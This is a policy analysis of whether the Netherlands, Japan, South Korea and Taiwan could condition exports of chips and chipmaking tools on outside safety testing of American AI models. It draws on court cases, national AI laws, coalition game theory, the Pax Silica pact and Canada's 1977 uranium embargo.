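Dutch courts have forced their government to stop exports within an American-led supply chain. A warehouse in the Netherlands sends F-35 fighter parts to several countries that fly the jet. A general licence from 2016 let the parts go to Israel without a decision on each shipment. After the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the trade minister reviewed the licence and kept it. The campaign groups Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued the state.

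They lost at first, but won on appeal on 12 February 2024. The appeal court found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets to commit serious violations of the laws of war, and ordered the government to stop the exports. The government changed the licence and appealed.

On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because courts must show great restraint on security and foreign policy. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence using the clear-risk test and left the ban in force in the meantime. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, explain that the minister had no duty to reopen the licence, but that once he did, he had to withdraw permission if he found a clear risk, whatever the diplomatic consequences.

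The government said on the day of the ruling that resuming exports then would be "unreasonable", according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling* (2025). PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the government also kept the ban after the reassessment.

The ban probably had much less effect on Israel's supply of parts. Government lawyers had argued that it was effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, according to WorldECR (2025). The Dutch defence ministry also wanted diplomats to look for ways to keep deliveries going from other countries, according to Joop's *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), which cites documents seen by the broadcaster NOS. PAX says only that no Dutch parts have gone "directly" to Israel since the 2024 order. In July 2024 a judge in The Hague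 refused to extend the ban to Dutch parts sent to other F-35 countries, including the United States. Parts could therefore still reach Israel indirectly, but public evidence does not show whether particular parts from the Dutch warehouse did.

The rule that decided this case would not apply to a safety condition. European arms-export criteria oblige governments to refuse exports of military goods if there is a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. No similar rule obliges them to refuse exports of chipmaking machines because an AI developer has skipped its safety tests. The Supreme Court is also unlikely to create one. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for following the wording of the arms-trade rules closely and paying too little attention to their purpose.

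Campaigners might try human rights law instead. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the same court ordered the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster because climate change threatened its residents' lives and homes. A similar claim about AI would need strong evidence of danger, and a court would be more likely to order the state to regulate AI at home than to restrict ASML.

If the Netherlands adopted a binding rule on AI safety, the F-35 case suggests that Dutch judges would enforce it even against the government's wishes. Dutch ministers could then tell Washington that they had no choice. The case is poor evidence of how Washington would react, because the United States could get the aircraft parts from other suppliers but has no other source of EUV machines.

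### What the four governments ask of AI developers

The EU requires the most of AI developers. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds outside evaluation in many cases. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a developer or restrict its model in the EU. For a Dutch minister who wanted American models tested, the act would thus be a more direct method than withholding machines from TSMC. It offers less against the risks of models that developers use only internally, since its duties mainly concern models they put on the European market.

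South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to make any frontier developer change a release date. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

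Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. It calls for companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give advice. Japan also has an AI safety institute and led the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries agreed on voluntary guidance for advanced AI. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets out principles and requires ministries to develop rules for different levels of risk, but puts few direct duties on frontier developers.

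The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea took AI safety seriously enough to sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023. South Korea co-hosted the next AI safety summit, in Seoul, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A holder could base a safety condition on this promise and ask developers to prove that they were keeping it. None of the summit texts connects the promise to chip supplies.

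The same governments spend heavily to help their chip companies sell more. In 2024 the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for transport, housing and training around Eindhoven, after ASML said it might expand abroad. Japan plans more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by 2030. South Korea has set up a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips and other strategic industries. Taiwan gives its chipmakers tax credits for research at home.

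Governments mostly treat AI safety and chip supply as separate areas of policy. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents, mainly from national governments, and found that about a third of all references to the AI supply chain concerned four topics: public investment, standards, data governance and datasets. A third of the 137 supply-chain elements they looked for did not appear. A ministry that does not mention a supplier in its AI strategy is unlikely to have planned how to use that supplier against an American developer.

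### The missing proposal

No minister, parliament or political party in the four countries appears to have proposed making chip supplies depend on AI safety. No such proposal appears in the most likely places: export-control rules and announcements, Dutch parliamentary questions and motions about ASML, coverage of Taiwan's chip controls, and the work of researchers and campaigners who want middle powers to use their leverage. The search did not cover all parliamentary records in Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, so it could have missed a question from a single member, but it is much less likely to have missed a government policy or a major party's commitment.

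The closest proposals come from outside government, such as the coalition treaty by Alfour and colleagues and Forethought's plan to demand a pause as a later step. The lawmakers whose support ControlAI has publicised are in Britain and Canada.

The Dutch government is openly resisting Washington over ASML, but its campaign against the MATCH Act is little evidence that it wants to impose safety conditions. The campaign aims to protect ASML's business in China, while a safety condition would restrict ASML's business further, and AI safety has had no visible part in the dispute. A Dutch politician could support both the campaign and a safety condition in the name of national control, but most of the companies and unions now backing the government would have reason to oppose the condition.

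Taiwan has shown more willingness to use its chips as leverage, though for a different purpose. After the South Africa episode, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said that Taiwan was still considering chip export controls against countries that harmed its interests, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Taiwan's diplomatic standing is a matter of survival for its government, and South Africa could not threaten the island's defence. A dispute with Washington over AI testing would not be a matter of survival, and Washington could threaten that defence.

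Governments could change their minds quickly after a serious accident. South Korea stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014 but joined the allied export controls in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CSIS calls this a turning point for a country that had long avoided strict controls because it depends on exports. A major attack using an American AI model could have a similar effect, especially if it hurt people in one of the four countries. Washington might then want stricter testing too, and the four governments would have less need to threaten it.

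### What the suppliers want

The chip suppliers have a strong interest in letting American developers grow as fast as possible. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, with a projected need for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. On the day of the signing, South Korean President Lee Jae-myung met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Seoul. The plans also included data centres in South Korea. Cutting OpenAI's supply would therefore damage a partnership that Lee had publicly supported.

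Samsung also made the safety promises in Seoul in 2024, but as a developer of its own AI models. The promises did not require it to check how its memory customers behaved. If the government asked for such checks, Samsung would have to police its best customers while its rival Micron remained free to sell to them.

ASML's position is more mixed, because it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025. If American developers slowed, Mistral might gain some customers. But ASML earns far more from the chip factories that American AI spending pays for, and Mistral needs advanced chips too.

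TSMC would have particular reason to dislike a government order that singled out one buyer. It makes chips for competing companies, which trust it partly because it does not take sides. If Taiwan's government held back processors for one hyperscaler and released those for another, both would wonder which customer it might block next. An offer of extra supply to developers that accept testing would worry them less, as long as TSMC still met its existing contracts.

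Governments can overrule these companies, as the Dutch government did when it stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. That decision hurt ASML but pleased Washington. A supply cut over AI safety would set a government against both its leading exporter and its main ally.

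## Which coalition could hold together, and when its demand would be believed

A government in that position would want partners. It would not need them to cause a shortage, because the stages of chipmaking follow one another and the slowest one limits the rest:

processors delivered = min(materials, manufacturing, memory)

Each term is the number of processors the stage can support. If Taiwan cuts manufacturing to zero, output is zero, whatever Japan and South Korea do. The formula excludes new Dutch machines because withholding them only limits growth.

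Partners can share the burden of retaliation and close off substitutes. If Taiwan acted alone, Nvidia could slowly move orders to Samsung, and South Korea would profit. If South Korea acted alone, buyers would turn to Micron, an American company. But Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those two governments could limit that supply too.

A supply cut is also harder to end when several countries take part. Suppose Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all stopped supplies, and South Korea then made a deal with Washington. South Korea would export memory chips again, but Taiwan would still export no processors. Washington would have to settle with every government that had stopped supplies, and the last to settle could demand the most.

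But if action by one government is enough, each can hope that another will act. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this in 1983 as a "best-shot" problem, in which everyone benefits from the single largest effort but would rather someone else made it. Most governments would probably hope that Taiwan acted, since its supply cut would take effect fastest, although Taiwan has the most to fear.

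### Why each member would be tempted to leave

A small example shows how a worthwhile coalition can still fall apart. Four governments jointly demand outside testing of American models. All the numbers are invented and stand for points of national benefit:

- If the demand succeeds, every country gains 10 points, even one that has left the coalition, because safer models protect everybody.
- Each member that keeps up the cut loses 2 points in sales.
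- American retaliation costs 12 points in total, divided equally among the members that remain.
- A member that leaves escapes both costs and gets a separate American deal worth 2 points.
- The chance of success is 80% with four members and drops by 20 percentage points with each departure, because Washington expects the others to give in sooner.

When *n* members remain and the chance of success is *p*, a member that stays can expect 10*p* − 2 − 12/*n* points, and one that has left can expect 10*p* + 2.

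| Members still in the coalition | Chance of success | Each member that stays | Each member that has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3 | – |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 40% | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | −12 | 4 |
| 0 | 0% | – | 2 |

If all four stay, each gains 3 points. But if one leaves while the other three stay, it gains 8 and the others break even. Leaving is the better choice in every row, so all four leave and get 2 points each. A cynical government might even join just to be paid to leave.

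A penalty for leaving would have to exceed 5 points to keep a member that expected the other three to stay. A penalty of 7 would also keep a member that expected only two others to stay, but not one that expected only one other to stay. To keep every member regardless of what the others did, the penalty would have to exceed 14 points, which is more than the testing itself is worth. Smaller penalties therefore work only if the members already have some confidence in one another.

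The members would also have to collect the penalty. Trade sanctions on a member that leaves would hurt the countries imposing them, so those countries might not follow through. A deposit would be more reliable. Each government could pay the equivalent of 7 points into a fund before the cut began and forfeit the money if it resumed supply early. The other three would split a forfeited deposit and receive about 2.3 points each, more than enough to cover the extra point of retaliation each would bear after the fourth left.

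Washington might also put all its retaliation on one member. If Taiwan took the full 12 points, it would lose 6 points overall while the others gained 6 each. If each of the others then paid Taiwan 3 points, all four would be back at 3. That would be fair to Taiwan, but it would not stop anyone from leaving, since a member could still gain 5 points by leaving.

Money from outside the coalition could remove the temptation to leave. Countries such as Britain and Canada would benefit from testing without having to stop any exports. They would have to give each of the four members more than 5 points to make staying worthwhile, or more than 20 points in total. Three such countries could pay 7 points each, 21 in total, and still come out slightly ahead, because with an 80% chance of success each could expect a benefit of 8 points.

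Coalition members would find it harder to share the harm from real retaliation, because a fund could compensate a Korean carmaker for a tariff but could not replace missiles that the United States did not deliver to Taiwan.

### The four holders on their own

Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop every stage of chip production from photoresist to finished processors, leaving buyers with almost no substitutes. They have much less in common politically, and no treaty obliges any of them to help another.

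Taiwan's diplomatic position is another obstacle. None of the other three recognises it as a state, and a formal pact with Taipei could lead China to punish them as well. The four could avoid a treaty by adopting identical export rules on the same day. But South Korea's strongest legal ground for such a rule is cooperation with other countries on export controls, and a Korean court might ask whether an unwritten understanding with Taiwan qualified as such cooperation.

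Taiwan and South Korea are also commercial rivals. Samsung competes with TSMC to manufacture other firms' chips, so it would gain new customers if Taiwan cut chip supplies for longer than South Korea did. A separate deal with the United States would therefore bring South Korea those customers as well as tariff relief.

### A European group, with or without Japan

A group built around the Netherlands and Germany would be slower to hurt American developers but better protected. Adding Zeiss and Trumpf would not worsen a shortage that ASML could cause alone, and EU law would probably stop Germany from using Zeiss's mirrors to punish the Dutch for leaving the group. Germany would mainly contribute its economic weight and its influence in Brussels. European governments also share a customs union, so a tariff on Dutch goods would concern all of them.

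According to *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, the Dutch could not expect much help from the rest of the EU when Washington pressed them over ASML's sales to China, and Washington brought its support for Ukraine into those talks. If that is right, the security threat to a European coalition is larger than the small number of American troops in the Netherlands suggests, because every member would fear the effect on Ukraine.

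Japan could help the coalition's pressure take effect sooner, since a photoresist cut would probably be felt faster than a halt in the supply of Dutch machines. Europe could make that cut harder to get around, because a coalition that included Belgium could block sales from the joint venture there that supplied Korean buyers after 2019.

Taiwan and South Korea would only have to tolerate a cut imposed by others, but it would idle their factories first. Tolerating it might be easier for them than acting openly against Washington, though they would lose output for a demand they had not made.

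### Greenland as a test of European unity

Europe had a chance to act together in January 2026, when its own territory was threatened. On 17 January President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The eight were Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. The tariffs were to start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June, and last until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland.

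The eight governments issued a joint statement of protest. In an earlier dispute, the EU had also drawn up retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and then suspended them. They would take effect in early February unless the EU extended the suspension. President Macron of France wanted to go further and use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, while Germany was more cautious.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could matter for chips because it covers export restrictions, including on goods already under export control. It would let the EU act as a bloc on a matter that national governments normally decide. Triggering it takes the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

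The instrument is also so slow that a Taiwanese hold on processors could begin and end before the EU's countermeasures were ready. The German foreign-policy institute SWP (2026) recommended it as the best way to show resolve, partly because starting the procedure opens a structured negotiation and does not in itself escalate the dispute. But SWP warned that the EU would have to start within two weeks to have countermeasures within four to six months.

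DenkWerk, a Dutch think tank, came close to proposing a supply cut when it called for considering limits on ASML's exports to the United States. Its aim was to protect Danish territory and was unrelated to AI safety. The limits would mainly have affected chip factories on American soil, such as those run by Intel and Micron, and TSMC's plants in Arizona. They would have had little effect on the flow of AI processors from Taiwan, but they could have slowed the American effort to make chips domestically. The Dutch government did not adopt the idea.

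On 21 January Trump met Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who now leads NATO. Trump announced a framework for a future deal on Greenland and dropped the tariffs. The EU had not triggered the Anti-Coercion Instrument. CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening* describes Europe as slow to respond collectively, despite clear warnings from Washington.

The retreat has several possible causes. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, members of the European Parliament had halted work on the trade deal with Washington, and Rutte had offered a way out. Europe refused to give up Greenland and Washington backed down first, which supports the case for a coalition. However, the Europeans were defending the existing situation, so they could succeed by refusing. They also agreed on their goal from the start, whereas they would not start out in agreement about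 testing American AI models.

### Pooling everything middle powers have

After Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the investor Judith Dada outlined a much broader coalition in *The Economist*. According to guywj's summary, it would seek access to the best American models by combining Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

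guywj accepts that Washington could pick off the members one by one, but notes that Leicht's $500 billion project to build a frontier model would have the same weakness. Pooling leverage would test whether the allies can stay together before they spend the money. If they could, the same organisation could later run the larger project.

The list offers less leverage for imposing safety conditions than its length suggests. A government can stop a shipment of memory chips at the border, but Britain cannot easily stop its engineers from working for American companies, and many already do. Norway sells its energy mostly to Europe. Canada could disrupt energy supplies to the United States, but that would hurt American households as well as AI developers and invite much heavier retaliation. guywj's summary also omits Taiwan, whose supply cut would work fastest.

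The additional members would be more useful as funders, since they have less to lose in the chip trade and could pay into a compensation fund. A larger group would also make it harder for Washington to present the dispute as one country's ingratitude. But every new member would bring its own demands, and a group formed to win access might soon drop the demand for testing.

### Pax Silica

Three of the four holders already belong to a chip pact, Pax Silica, but the United States leads it. The pact began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

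Pax Silica's 24 members in June included Argentina, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That article also names Costa Rica, and techieray's *Ctrl+AI+Reg* (2026) adds Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Neither list includes Taiwan, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts it as part of the group.

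Pax Silica's founding declaration, included in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains no duty to supply and no penalties. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from outsiders, and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They call trustworthy AI systems essential but set no safety tests. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that draws on a Euronews report.

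The pact's promise of access did not protect its signatories in June, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Japan, South Korea and Britain had signed six months earlier. The Netherlands joined on 23 June, while the order was still in force. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) explains that the Dutch had attended the launch but waited to sign alongside the European Commission. The cabinet hoped to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner on technology security and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Five months later the MATCH Act was still gaining support.

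Washington has also used the pact to discourage strict regulation. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a statement in favour of "pro-innovation regulation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as choosing pro-growth policies over strict rules. A government that signed could still require safety tests because the statement is not binding, but Washington would quickly cite the signature in objecting to them.

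A smaller group went further on 15 November, when Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign. The ten signatories plan five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration treats economic coercion and disruption as threats to the supply chain. The drafters presumably had China in mind, but a South Korean hold on memory chip shipments would also fit that description.

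Pax Silica could hardly organise pressure on the United States, which founded it. Bean calls it a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner based on what that partner can offer. This is close to the structure in the example, where each member weighs staying in the coalition against its own deal with the United States. The rewards for membership are modest so far. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* mentions "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but says foreign companies appear unable to join the related American export programme.

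The pact would be more useful if Washington wanted a safety condition itself. Officials from the relevant countries already meet through it. The State Department is also seeking a contractor, with up to $50 million in funding, for a system to verify high-value technology cargo, starting in Panama. Such a system combines shipping records with customs declarations and could help suppliers find out where a batch of processors ends up. The United States would control the money and probably much of the data, so the other members could not rely on the system in a dispute with Washington.

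### Canada's uranium embargo

Canada once got its allies to accept stricter conditions by stopping their supplies. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. That December Canada announced new terms for selling uranium and reactors. Buyers would have to accept inspections of everything Canada supplied for as long as it existed. They would also need Canada's consent before passing the material on, enriching it to a high level, or reprocessing it to extract plutonium.

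Canada gave existing customers a year to renegotiate their agreements, then extended the deadline by another year. When the European Community and Japan still had not agreed, Canada stopped their uranium shipments on 1 January 1977. About a year later both accepted stricter terms and shipments resumed. Canada compromised on reprocessing, at first requiring the Europeans to consult it but not to get its permission.

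India and Pakistan refused Canada's terms, and Canada ended nuclear cooperation with both in 1976. Both later built nuclear weapons. The conditions therefore worked only on buyers that did not much want such weapons.

| | Canadian uranium, 1977 | Chips and AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | Allied governments that bought the uranium | American developers, usually several contracts away |
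| Connection between goods and condition | Inspections followed the uranium itself | One chip can serve many users, and installed chips keep running |
| Inspectors | An international agency and a European one were already at work | Government testers exist, but no agreed standard or authority |
| Washington's view | Wanted similar safeguards | Prefers light regulation |
| Buyers' power to retaliate | Canada did not depend on them for its defence | The United States protects all four suppliers |
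| Other suppliers | Several, though some were adopting similar terms | Almost none for years |
| Supplier's losses | A small part of the economy | Very large for Taiwan and South Korea, small for Japan |

The chip suppliers would be harder to replace than the uranium suppliers were. Europe and Japan could buy uranium elsewhere, though this became less attractive as Australia adopted strict terms of its own in 1977 and the main nuclear exporters worked out common guidelines.

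Washington's attitude matters more. The Carter administration was trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in March 1978 Congress passed a law that made American nuclear exports depend on similar conditions. Canada was therefore pressing its customers for something that its protector, the United States, also wanted. Because the chip suppliers would be pressing the United States itself, which protects them too, the success of 1977 is weak evidence on whether a coalition could overcome American opposition.

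Canada's method is easier to copy. It published its terms two years before it stopped any shipments to Europe or Japan, applied them to friends as well as to India, and tied them to inspections that already existed. It also accepted an incomplete result rather than continue the embargo. If chip suppliers wanted outside testing, they could likewise publish the standard well in advance and settle for less than a veto over new models.

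### What would make Washington believe the threat

A threat is believable if carrying it out would be better for the coalition than backing down. This holds when

*p* × *V* + *R* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the cut works, *V* is the value of the condition to the coalition, *R* is the damage that backing down would do to its reputation, and *C* is the cost of lost sales and retaliation. At present *C* is very large, and no government in the four countries has shown that it puts a high value on *V*.

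A small request reduces both *C* and *V*, and probably raises *p*. Suppose that in the earlier example the request is worth only 5 points, lost sales and the American deal are worth 1 point each, and total retaliation falls to 2 points. With the same chances of success, each of the four members gains 2.5 points by staying, and a member that leaves gains 4. A penalty of just over 1.5 points would now keep the coalition together, compared with just over 5 before.

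The cut would have to be small too. Washington would not believe that Taiwan would give up months of chip sales for a month of testing, but it might believe a threat to delay one hyperscaler's order by two weeks. Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for work on conflict and bargaining, argued that a threat is more believable when it is carried out in small steps, because whoever makes it loses little at each step and shows that the next may follow. But a short delay would also give a developer less reason to comply, so it would work best where the developer had no strong objection to the demand.

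Applying the rule to all buyers would raise *R*. If Taiwan had published a testing standard for every AI developer, excusing one American company would weaken the standard for everyone else, and Taiwan could cite that as a reason to hold firm. The rule would also look less like an attack on the United States, though American companies would still bear most of the burden because they buy most of the world's AI chips. European and Asian developers would also have to meet the standard, which would create opponents at home, including Samsung in South Korea and Mistral, ASML's French partner, in Europe.

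Support inside the United States could change both *p* and *C*. In a white paper in June 2026, Google proposed an independent body under federal oversight that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and check voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). A coalition that asked for audits to that standard would be asking Google for something the company had already endorsed. A developer that already pays for outside tests might also welcome the requirement because it would delay competitors.

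Google's proposal keeps the standards and the oversight under American control. The company might support the aim and still oppose a Dutch or Taiwanese licence condition, especially one that made a voluntary audit compulsory. Allies in Congress could do more, since they could oppose tariffs or delays in arms deliveries while the dispute continued. They would need their own reasons to believe in the testing, because few American politicians want to defend a foreign government that is holding up American goods.

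A serious AI accident would raise *V* immediately, and also *p* if it alarmed American voters. But the uranium case suggests that governments can be slow to impose supply conditions after a shock. Canada announced its new terms seven months after India's test, but took more than two and a half years to stop shipments to Europe and Japan. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time, so suppliers that wanted to act after an accident would need a draft rule and a legal basis ready beforehand.

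A lapse in American defence guarantees would reduce the part of *C* that worries Taiwan and South Korea most, because a president cannot threaten to withdraw protection that has already gone. But an abandoned ally would have more urgent things to ask for in exchange for its chips than AI testing. South Korea would want replacement weapons and help against North Korea, and Taiwan would probably offer Washington almost anything to regain its support. Only the Netherlands, which has other allies, might still have leverage to use for AI testing, and even it might prefer to trade ASML's machines for F-35 spare parts.

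An agreement between the United States and China would do the most to reduce the drawbacks of restricting chip supplies. American officials could no longer argue that any delay helps China, and Washington would have little reason to punish allies for enforcing limits it had accepted. The suppliers could check that chips went only to data centres that followed the agreed rules, and hold back deliveries from those that did not. Their export licences would be useful against a company that broke the rules, and perhaps against either power if it began to cheat. A threat to cut supplies to the United States would then be more believable than it is today, because the allies would be enforcing an American promise and could expect China to keep its own only if they did.
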